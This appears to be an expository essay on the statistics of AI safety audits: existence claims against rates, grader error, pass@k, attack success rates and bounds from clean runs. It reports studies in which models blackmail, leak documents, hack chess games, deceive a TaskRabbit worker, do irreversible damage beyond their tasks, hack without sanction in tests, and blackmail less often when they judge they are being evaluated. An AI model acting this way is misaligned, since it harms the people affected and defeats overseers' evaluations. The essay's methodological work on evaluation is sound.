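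Suppose a report on the 100-run log has room for five transcripts, and the auditor prints as many positive runs as will fit. If the report contains two, the log had exactly two positive runs, and the posterior mean of p under the uniform prior is 3/102, or 0.029. If it contains five, the log had at least five, and the mean is 0.525. A reader who treated two printed transcripts as two runs chosen in advance would get a mean of 3/4, because they would not infer that the other 98 runs were negative.

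Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment* shows how a summary can differ from the results behind it. Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies and gave them access to email and an opportunity to do harm. The paper's summary reads, "In at least some cases, models from all developers resorted to malicious insider behaviors". This would be true if only one run per developer had gone wrong, even if some of the 16 models never misbehaved.

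The full text gives rates out of 100 samples. In one scenario, all 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes, at rates from 4% to 100%. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of samples. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. The cautious phrase "at least some cases" greatly understates the results for some of these models and hides the differences between them.

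An existence claim also can't distinguish the main experiments from the control condition, in which the models faced no threat and no conflict of goals. Maverick leaked information in one of 100 control samples, so "at least one run leaked" was true there too. In the scenario with a conflict of goals, Maverick leaked in 44% of samples, a difference that is visible only when the rates are reported.

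But even an exact rate depends on how Anthropic found the scenario. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. The 96% for Opus 4 is therefore like a run that an auditor reports after searching for a positive one. The other 14 models are a partial check, because nobody had tuned the scenario to them and most also had high rates of blackmail. These rates don't measure how often a model would meet such a situation outside a test. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of the behaviour in real deployments and didn't expect such scenarios to be common for the models of the time.

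The report also contains figures that cover only some of the samples or models. In a separate test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation. Of the 500 samples, the model stated that the situation was real in 107 and that it was in an evaluation in 324. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. Someone could truthfully quote either number as Opus 4's blackmail rate "in the test". For a more extreme scenario, Anthropic left out models that took the harmful action in more than 1% of control samples, because it judged that they had misunderstood the situation. Its statement about "the majority of models" in that scenario refers to the ten that remained.

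AI scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, and compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every sign that his own chimpanzee made, he found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising.

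Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in reports about AI. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, but people who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. One study reported that models "often" hack a chess game when they play against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, so "often" covered two very different rates. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing each example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

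*Agentic Misalignment* follows this recommendation well in its full text but poorly in its summary. The critics' main objection, though, is that we can learn little from such a contrived scenario about how common the behaviour would be elsewhere. That objection is sound. They also remark that the paper's researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. This remark is a little unfair, because Anthropic explains this in the main text too.

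Defenders of showcase examples can reply that a search for failures has a different purpose. If a developer claims that its model never does something, a single genuine case refutes the claim, no matter how long the search took or how carefully someone chose the case. If "never" is true, the probability of a positive run is zero under any selection rule. Downey (2025) likewise notes in *The Raven Paradox* that one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black.

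Evidence for "never" depends much more on the procedure. Downey imagines a small world with 9 ravens and 19 other things, and a prior probability of 10% that all the ravens are black. If someone picks a thing at random and gets a red apple, the probability stays at 10%. If someone picks from the things that aren't black and gets something other than a raven, the probability rises to about 15%, because this check could have turned up a raven of another colour. In the same way, a clean run supports "the model never does this" only if the auditor's procedure could have produced a positive run instead. A clean run that a developer chose to show doesn't support it, since almost any model has some clean runs.

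Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply about worst cases and answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. One wrong call might be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which. This is a good answer if the claim is that the player tends to cheat, but one wrong call is enough to disprove the claim that the player never makes one. Which claim matters depends on what the developer promised. If the promise was that the model would never fail in ordinary use, a failure in a scenario that ordinary use would not produce doesn't break it.

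### When the grader is wrong

A single run refutes the claim that a model "never" does something only if the model really did it in that run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion an auditor cares about from the grader's verdict, which is only a proxy for it. When few runs meet the criterion, even a very accurate grader can be wrong about most of the runs it flags.

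Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 independent runs of a model whose true rate of positive runs is 0.1%. The grader flags 90% of positive runs and mistakenly flags 0.1% of negative ones. In a million such runs, on average, 1,000 would be positive and the grader would flag 900 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 999,000 negative runs. The probability that a flagged run is positive is therefore 900/1,899, or about 0.47.

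The existence claim is more reliable. An audit of 1,000 runs has at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001899)^1000, or 0.851, and at least one correct flag with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or 0.594. If the grader has flagged anything, the probability that at least one flag is correct is 0.594/0.851, or 0.70. In the same case, the sentence "at least one of the 1,000 runs had the property" has a slightly higher probability of being true, 0.73, because a log whose flags are all false may contain a positive run that the grader missed.

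| What the auditor concludes from the flags | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| "This flagged run had the property" | 0.47 |
| "At least one flagged run had the property" | 0.70 |
| "At least one of the 1,000 runs had the property" | 0.73 |

Naming the run makes the statement more likely to be false here, whereas with a perfect grader it added information at no risk. If there is only one flag, the existence claim and the claim that names the run are equally likely to be true, because the first two rows then describe the same run and both probabilities are 0.47. Counting flags also overstates the rate, since the grader flags about 1.9 runs per 1,000 when only one is positive.

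Unchecked flags can't refute "never" either. If the model's true rate were zero, this grader would still flag at least one of 1,000 runs with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. An auditor who kept going until the first flag would be certain to get one eventually, after 1,000 runs on average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives, and that stopping on the grader's verdict changes which responses the model generates.

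Suppose a human reads the flagged run and confirms the flag. If the human never errs, the probability that this run had the property rises from 0.47 to 1, and both existence claims become certain. If the human accepts 95% of correct flags and 5% of false ones, the probability rises to 855/(855 + 50), or about 0.945. The second figure assumes that the human and the grader make mistakes independently. If both read only the transcript of the booking agent that announces a flight it never booked, they will probably make the same mistake, and the confirmation adds very little.

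Confirmation removes false flags but doesn't correct for how the run was selected. If the auditor searched all 1,000 runs and then had one flag confirmed, the reader learns that the log contains a positive run, but the run's number still gives no further information about p. Checking only the flagged runs also misses any positive runs that the grader didn't flag. In the example, even if the human rejects every flag, there is about a 9.5% chance that the log contains a positive run the grader missed. Finding such runs takes a lot of reading, because only about one in 10,000 unflagged runs is positive.

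Real graders can disagree with each other far more often than this one errs. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a keyword check judged 144 of 150 cases to be safety failures, while a language model with written scoring instructions judged 4 to be failures. They point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, and that finding out would require independent labels for the individual responses.

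A careful reviewer also can't make up for a bad definition of the property. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that definition perfectly. The chess study had a milder form of this problem. According to Summerfield and colleagues, its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A human who applied that definition correctly would confirm such games as hacks, even if the model had just played a bad move.

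## How does "at least one success in k tries" differ from a success rate?

An auditor can turn an existence claim into a score by making k tries at each of many tasks and reporting the share of tasks with at least one success. Evaluators call this score pass@k. For a single task with a success rate of p per try, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A "success" can be any property of a try, so the same formula applies to solving a problem and to taking a forbidden action.

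In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them when it had one try per problem, and 70.2% at least once when it had 100 tries per problem.

A stricter score requires all k tries to succeed, which has probability p^k. Milletarì and Kundu write it as pass^k and use it to measure whether a success is reproducible, while pass@k measures whether retries can rescue a task. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex had per-try rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. From these rates we can calculate the other scores:

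| Per-try rate | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 17% | 84.5% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | almost 0% |

If one success in 100 tries is enough, the first two problems look equally easy, although Codex usually fails the second. If all ten tries must succeed, the second problem looks as hard as the third.

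Which score matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone attacking a computer network can often retry and needs only one success, so the at-least-one-in-k rate is a better guide to the threat. A traveller who asks an agent to book a flight depends on the per-try rate. A company that gives an agent the same routine job every day, with nobody checking the results, needs every try to succeed.

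Retries also help only if someone can tell which try worked. Codex-S, a version with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single try. With 100 tries and the problem's own tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program with the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word), it solved 44.5%. Most forbidden actions do harm whether or not anyone can identify the try that produced them. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 100, the harm occurs even if nobody finds that run.

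### Estimating the score from a log

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k runs per task and check whether any succeeded. This gives only a yes or a no for each task, so the result varies a lot from one audit to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 runs per task for values of k up to 100. If c of the n runs on a task succeeded, their estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

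where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures, so the formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one success. The score for a whole test is the average of these estimates over the tasks.

Suppose 4 of 10 runs succeeded, a success rate of 40%, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 20 of them include only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in three tries is therefore 1 − 20/120, or 83.3%. The estimated chance that all three succeed is C(4, 3)/C(10, 3) = 4/120, or 3.3%. The same ten runs can therefore give 40%, 83.3% or 3.3%, depending on the rule.

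Putting the observed 40% into the formulas for a known rate would give 1 − 0.6^3 = 78.4% for at least one success in three tries and 0.4^3 = 6.4% for three successes. These figures are biased because the calculation allows the same run to be drawn more than once among the three tries. Over many audits, it underestimates the at-least-one-in-k rate on average and overestimates the all-k rate. The combinatorial estimates are correct on average if the runs are independent.

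An unbiased estimate is correct on average but can still be imprecise. In the log of 100 runs in which only run 17 was positive, the estimate for k = 10 is 10%, because a random choice of ten runs includes run 17 one time in ten. For k = 100, the only possible choice is the whole log, so the estimate is 100%. But if the true rate is 1%, a new set of 100 runs would contain a positive run with a probability of only 63.4%. The estimator is still unbiased, because 63.4% of such audits would produce an estimate of 100% and the rest would produce 0%. When k equals the number of runs, n, the score for a single task is therefore always 100% or 0%, and shows only whether any run was positive.

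The formula also gives wrong results if n counts something other than independent tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that sets n to the number of unit tests, the automatic checks that a program must pass. Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5. With k = 5, the formula gives 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, for the first and 100% for the second. Each figure comes from a single attempt, and both attempts failed, since a correct program passes all its tests.

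Jiang and colleagues call this current practice, but they demonstrate it with simulated agents. Simulations can show how large the error is, but not how common. They also ran a real coding agent once on each of five tasks. Its programs passed 80% of the tests on average, but it fully solved only one task.

### The same average, different results

Pass@k can be calculated from a model's average per-try success rate only if every task has the same rate. The three Codex problems have an average rate of 35.8%. If each had that rate, ten tries would solve a problem with probability 1 − 0.642^10, or 98.8%. Their actual average pass@10 is 63.1%, because ten tries rarely solve the hardest problem and add little on the easiest, which one try usually solves.

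The gap can be much wider. All the rows in the next table have an average per-try rate of 10%:

| How the rate varies between tasks | At least one in 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a rate of 10% | 65.1% | almost 0% |
| Half have a rate of 20%, the rest 0% | 44.6% | almost 0% |
| A fifth have a rate of 50%, the rest 0% | 20.0% | 0.02% |
| A tenth always succeed, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

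In the first row, the calculation is 1 − 0.9^10. In the last row, the model can't do nine tasks in ten, however many times it tries. Retries help most on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

These two rows are also the extremes. If the average per-try rate is m, the average at-least-one-in-k rate lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. It can't be lower than m because an extra try never turns a solved task into an unsolved one. It can't be higher than 1 − (1 − m)^k because each additional try adds less than the one before, so when rates differ between tasks, those above m raise the average less than those below m lower it. For m = 10% and k = 10, the reader knows only that the score is between 10% and 65.1%. Narrowing that range requires the number of successes for each task, or at least how many tasks had each number of successes.

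Comparing the scores for one try and 100 tries shows how much success rates vary between problems. If Codex had a success rate of 28.8% on every problem, 100 tries would have solved practically all of them, not 70.2%. A problem with a success rate of 5% or more has at most a 0.6% chance of staying unsolved after 100 tries, so at least 29% of the problems must have had rates below 5%. This assumes that both scores come from the same sampling settings, but the settings may differ. Chen and colleagues found that more random sampling gave better results for large k, because more varied programs are more likely to include a correct one.

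Which of two models scores higher can also depend on k. If one model always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, and another succeeds 5% of the time on every task, the first has the higher per-try success rate, 10%. With ten tries per task, the first model still solves 10% of the tasks, while the second solves 40.1% on average.

Milletarì and Kundu found a milder case in real results. They compared two versions of the model Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after additional training, on about 500 tasks from five areas of business, such as retail and banking support. The average success rate across the five areas rose from about 52% to 61%. For at least one success in five tries, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 tries the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The estimated chance that all k tries succeed did improve. The additional training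 seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

The same effect can hide progress on safety. Suppose a developer reduces the rate of a forbidden action from 50% to 20% on every task in a test. The probability of at least one forbidden action in 20 runs barely changes, from almost 100% to 98.8%. An auditor who reports only this score would miss a large improvement for anyone who uses the model once. But someone who can try 20 times to make the model misbehave is almost as likely to succeed as before.

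### 0.89 against 0.31

Researchers who test a model's safeguards usually report an attack success rate. This is normally the share of harmful requests in the test that succeeded, not the share of attempts. If the tester makes several attempts per request, one harmful response is often enough to count the request as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two methods on the same model. One method scored 0.89 with 392 responses per request, and the other scored 0.31 with one response per request.

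They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A request that succeeds in only 1% of responses would count as a success under the first rule with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. If all requests had the same rate, 0.56% would be enough to produce the score of 0.89. If the second method had also had 392 tries per request, it could have scored anywhere from 0.31 to almost 1, depending on how its successes varied between requests. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers which method was more effective.

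The 0.89 is not exactly an "at least one of 392" figure, because a separate scoring model chose one response for each request and the grader saw only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that this lowered the score only modestly compared with having the grader judge every response.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition alone raises the score. An earlier study had tested 160 unmodified requests on another model, and 31% of them succeeded with one response each. When they sampled 50 responses to each of the same requests, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries per request, though with a different grader.

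Some of the rise from 0.31 to 0.83 may come from the more random sampling setting used in the reruns, rather than from the number of tries. A third experiment, with 100 requests, helps to separate the two effects. As the sampling became more random, the average rate for a single response stayed close to 0.2 over most settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose. Variation between tasks again explains the difference. The rate fell for many requests but moved from practically zero to slightly above it for others, and over 49 tries even a small rate gives a substantial chance of at least one harmful response.

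Nguyen and colleagues obtained a similar result with 50 unmodified requests. With one response per request, their stricter grader found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted 25 of the 50 requests (50%) as successes, and a simple keyword check counted all 50. Because one harmful response was enough for a request to count, the 50% could reflect as few as 25 harmful responses out of 5,000 (0.5%). Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every method in a comparison the same number of responses.

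All three score increases come from versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, so they don't show how well current models refuse harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. A score for "at least one in k" can rise because the model is less safe, because the tester made more tries, or because the same average rate is spread over more requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that their code often omits the calculation, so readers may not be able to tell these explanations apart.

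### Audits that run each task once

Repeated runs make rare behaviour more visible, so an audit with only one run per task can miss it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often such an audit would miss damage that a model is capable of doing. Khurdi gave AI agents 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems. Every run started with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the contents before and after. Damage meant an irreversible change outside the scope of the task. No language model took part in the grading, which avoids the errors of graders that read only a transcript.

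The study covered nine models and 2,128 runs, with 8, 16 or 32 runs for each combination of model and task in the main tests. In the most revealing task, the agent had to stop and wait for a committee's approval before it changed a live system. These were some of the results:

| Model | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 |
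| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 |

No combination of model and task produced damage in every run, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. For each combination with any damage, Khurdi calculated the share of runs without damage, which is the probability that a single run would miss the problem. This probability averaged 0.80 over 13 combinations from the four models used to develop the test, and 0.575 over five combinations from three models kept aside for confirmation. The study plan required at least eight combinations for confirmation, so Khurdi doesn't treat the second figure as confirmation.

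Even this small result depends on how the average is weighted. The average is 0.575 if each of the five combinations has equal weight, but 0.494 if each of the 42 runs with damage does, because combinations with frequent damage then count for more. The study plan had set a threshold of 0.5, which lies between the two averages, and its wording allowed either weighting. Khurdi reports both results and explains the ambiguity.

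The average miss rate of 0.80 is probably too low to represent all combinations that can produce damage. A combination entered the pool only if at least one of its eight runs did damage, so none could have a measured miss rate above 7/8, or 0.875. A combination that does damage in 5% of runs has a 0.95^8, or 66%, chance of showing none in eight runs, so most such combinations were left out of the average.

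The miss rate also applies to a single task, while an audit usually covers many. In the confirmation group, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did damage on three of the 20 tasks, at rates of 12/16, 10/16 and 4/16. If these are its true rates and the runs are independent, an audit that runs each task once has a 7% chance of missing all three problems (0.25 × 0.375 × 0.75), and so a 93% chance of finding at least one. It has only a 12% chance of finding all three (0.75 × 0.625 × 0.25). Such an audit could therefore be fairly reliable for detecting that the model does damage on at least one task, but very unreliable for listing every task on which it can do damage.

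For Claude Opus 4.6, which did damage on only one task, the two questions have the same answer. A single run of that task misses the problem with probability 27/32, or 84%. An auditor would need 18 runs to bring that below 5%, since (27/32)^18 is 4.7%. Khurdi concludes that audits before release can't certify an agent that acts on real systems, and that checks should happen at the moment of each irreversible action. The data don't support a conclusion that broad. The data are strong evidence against audits with one run per task, but 18 runs would usually have exposed the problem with Opus.

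The paper's title is also broader than its evidence. Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, and used four of the models to tune them. Khurdi admits that the result is weak evidence about the tasks agents meet in ordinary use. Finding no constant failure in five combinations is statistically compatible with up to 45% of damaging combinations failing every time. For the combinations Khurdi tested, however, the evidence against constant failure is conclusive, because a single clean run refutes it.

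### What are the numbers counting?

Two 2026 AISI reports each give several counts of the same events. The first is about the July hacking incident. The second, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

| | July incident | Network simulation |
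|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | At least one of 122 runs contained unsanctioned action | At least one of 10 attempts completed the network |
| Rate claim | 10 of 122 runs did (8.2%) | 3 of 10 attempts did (30%) |
| Another count | 19 unsanctioned actions | An average of 22 of 32 steps per attempt |

The last row is easy to misread. A passage from AISI's technical report on the incident, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, gives "19 instances" and 122 attempts but not the number of runs that contained those instances. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reported 19 actions. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, almost twice the share of runs that contained any such action. This figure is the average number of actions per run, so it would exceed 100% if a few agents had taken enough actions, even if all the other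 runs had been clean.

Even the count of "19 actions" depends on how finely someone divides an agent's behaviour. Creating three fake accounts to deceive one person could be one action or three. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting runs avoids this problem but hides severity, because a run with one minor violation counts as much as one with a long campaign against a software project.

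The 8.2% rate also depends on the runs counted, which used a particular mix of models and two simulated networks. In some of these runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope.

In the network simulation, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but that percentage is not its chance of success. The three complete attempts account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The average number of steps can help estimate how far an attack would get, but the number of completed attempts matters more for judging whether a model can take over the whole network.

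AISI uses the result mainly as evidence of capability. One complete attack is enough to show that capability, at least on this network, which had no active defenders. An audit with a single attempt would have had about a 70% chance of missing it.

The existence claim is much less informative about what an attacker could expect. With three successes in ten attempts, the estimated probability of at least one success in three tries is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. The estimate for three successes in a row is 1/120, or 0.8%. Both estimates are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the per-try rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the probability of at least one success in three tries could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

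*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10. On the first network, "at least one of ten attempts succeeded" is true of both versions, so it does not show the difference between them. The success rates do, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer version is better there. If both versions had the same success rate and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, there would be an 18% chance that at least 6 of those successes came from the newer version.

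Two audits with the same k may also give a model very different numbers of chances to succeed, because the token limit for each try can differ. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the first network and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Within an attempt, an agent can repeatedly abandon one approach and start another until it reaches the token limit. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each could use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but an auditor would report the first as "at least one in ten" and the second as a per-try rate.

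## What does "no sampled run had the property" establish?

If none of an auditor's 520 runs had the property, a reader who trusts the grader knows the result of every run, so the claim "at least one of the 520 runs had the property" is false. The reader learns much less about the model, because any per-run rate below 100% could produce 520 negative runs, although a high rate would very rarely do so. No finite number of runs can prove that the model will never produce a run with the property, because that claim covers every run anyone could make.

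A zero result can still make "never" more probable, by an amount that depends on the alternative. Take a reader who gives "never" a prior probability of 50% and gives the other 50% to one of these alternatives:

| Alternative to "never" | Probability of 520 negative runs under it | Probability of "never" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Beta(1, 99) prior, mean rate 1% | 16.0% | 86.2% |
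| A rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 51.3% |

The zero result is very strong evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but it hardly distinguishes a model that never misbehaves from one that does so in one run in 10,000. Occasional failures are also common in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* repeated the same prompts and found occasional failures in every model it tested, even at settings that make outputs less random.

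### The rule of three

We can limit the rate without choosing a prior by asking which rates would make the zero result surprising. If the runs are independent, n runs are all negative with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When none of the n runs in an audit has the property, the 95% upper confidence bound on the property's rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of finding no runs with the property would be less than 5%. For 520 runs, the bound is 0.57%, or about one run in 174.

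When p is small, the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is about 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

| Runs, all negative | Exact bound | 3/n |
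|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

The most plausible rates lie well below the bound. With a uniform prior, the mean of p after 520 negative runs is 1/522, or 0.19%. A 95% bound doesn't by itself mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, since that probability depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, 95% of the posterior lies below 0.573%, which nearly matches the bound. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, 95% of it lies below 0.48%.

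Audits often look for many kinds of misconduct in the same runs. If no run had any of them, the ceiling of 0.57% applies to their combined rate and therefore to each kind's rate. But suppose an auditor looks for 20 kinds in 520 runs, finds some of them, and claims that each of the others has a rate of at most 0.57%. If all 20 occur independently at a rate of 0.58%, each has a 4.9% chance of appearing in none of the runs. At least one kind will then be missed in 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%, of such audits, and the auditor's claim about it will be false.

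Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple correction for M kinds and n runs, ln(M/0.05)/n. For 20 kinds and 520 runs, the ceiling becomes 1.15%. They call this conservative and derive tighter bounds, but they prove that no useful bound can be calculated from the number of runs alone if the number of possible kinds is unlimited. This is a problem for the claim that an audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour, because nobody can list the possible new kinds in advance.

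### How often does a clean audit miss the problem?

Kaur calls (1 − p)^n, the probability that n runs show no failure, the false-certification probability. The three sizes below match public sets of test prompts, with one run per prompt:

| True rate | 313 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

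If the property occurs in 1% of runs, an auditor needs 299 prompts to bring the probability of seeing no run with it below 5%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Kaur writes that the second case requires more than 2,995, but 2,995 are enough.

The 73.1% is the probability that a model will have a clean audit if it misbehaves in 0.1% of runs. The name "false certification" makes this easy to confuse with the probability that a model with a clean audit misbehaves at that rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models never misbehave and the other 100 misbehave in 0.1% of runs. If each model is tested on 313 prompts, about 973 will have clean audits, and only 73 of those (7.5%) ever misbehave.

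*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) describes a case in which the true rate was known. To test how fully three small language models would explain a failure, Mao had them repeatedly call a software tool that failed at set rates. At the three lowest rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, none of the 90 series of 50 calls contained a failure. This is unsurprising, since even at 0.1% a series of 50 calls has a 95.1% chance of containing no failures. But Mao had predicted that explanations would collapse when failures became very rare, and the series without failures at first looked like that collapse.

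### Is a clean audit stronger evidence than one failure?

Kaur compares a zero result with a single failure among the same number of runs. Both results are evidence about two chosen hypotheses, a higher rate and a lower one. To see how strong the evidence is, we divide its probability under the higher rate by its probability under the lower. The table gives two of the five cases that Kaur calculates for 520 runs, in bits, where each bit stands for a factor of two in the odds:

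| Result of 520 runs | Is the rate 1% or 0.5%? | Is the rate 0.1% or 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 3.779 bits; divides the odds of 1% by 13.7 | 0.375 bits; divides the odds of 0.1% by 1.30 |
| One failure | 2.772 bits; divides the odds of 1% by 6.8 | 0.625 bits; multiplies the odds of 0.1% by 1.54 |

The clean audit is the stronger evidence in the first column, and the single failure is stronger in the second. They are equally strong when the higher rate is about ln(2)/n, which is 0.13% for 520 runs. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. It falls as the audit grows, to 0.033% for 2,100 runs.

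Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor that may profit from demands for better testing, but the figures in the table follow from short formulas and recalculation confirms them. In the first column, both the clean audit and the single failure are reassuring. A rate of 1% would produce 5.2 failures on average and a rate of 0.5% would produce 2.6, so a log with only one failure favours the lower rate. Kaur's abstract makes the two results sound opposed when it describes the clean audit as "outweighing a single reproduced failure" above the crossing rate.

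Kaur says that a single failure switches from favoring the higher rate to favoring the lower one when the higher rate passes 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. A clean audit is therefore stronger evidence than a failure that favors the higher rate only if that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. For example, if the two possible rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, seeing no failures divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.68, while seeing one failure multiplies them by 1.19.

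The crossing rate also depends on the pair of hypotheses. If the lower rate is a tenth of the higher instead of half, the crossing for 520 runs rises to about 0.25%. If the lower rate is zero, there is no crossing, because one genuine failure disproves "never" while no number of clean runs can disprove the alternative. An auditor checking whether a new version halved the failure rate should therefore weigh the same log quite differently from one checking a promise of "never".

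The same formulas give the number of clean runs an audit needs. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds between two possible rates and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then want enough clean runs to divide the odds of the higher rate by 100. That takes 915 runs to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Kaur uses 100,000 runs as an example of a practical limit and argues that below some rate, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

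### What if the runs are not independent?

Test sets often contain several versions of the same request. If 520 prompts consist of 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, the auditor has only 52 independent trials, which raises the ceiling from 0.57% to 5.6%.

The ceiling rises less when the results for different wordings are less correlated. Kaur gives the usual rough correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, 520 runs count as 274, and the ceiling is 1.1%. Kaur prefers a model that draws each request's rate from a Beta distribution, which gives a ceiling of about 0.82% for this example.

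Mao's study shows that a large number of calls can be misleading. The 30 series at a failure rate of 0.1% total 1,500 calls, which would put the ceiling at 0.2% if they were independent. But Mao used the same random seed for all 30 series, so they probably repeated one sequence of 50 draws, for which the ceiling is 5.8%.

The bound limits only the rate of runs that the grader would flag. If the grader flags only half of the positive runs, the bound on the true rate doubles to 1.15%. Kaur's formulas likewise hold for one fixed scoring rule, and a stricter rule changes the rate because it counts more outputs as failures.

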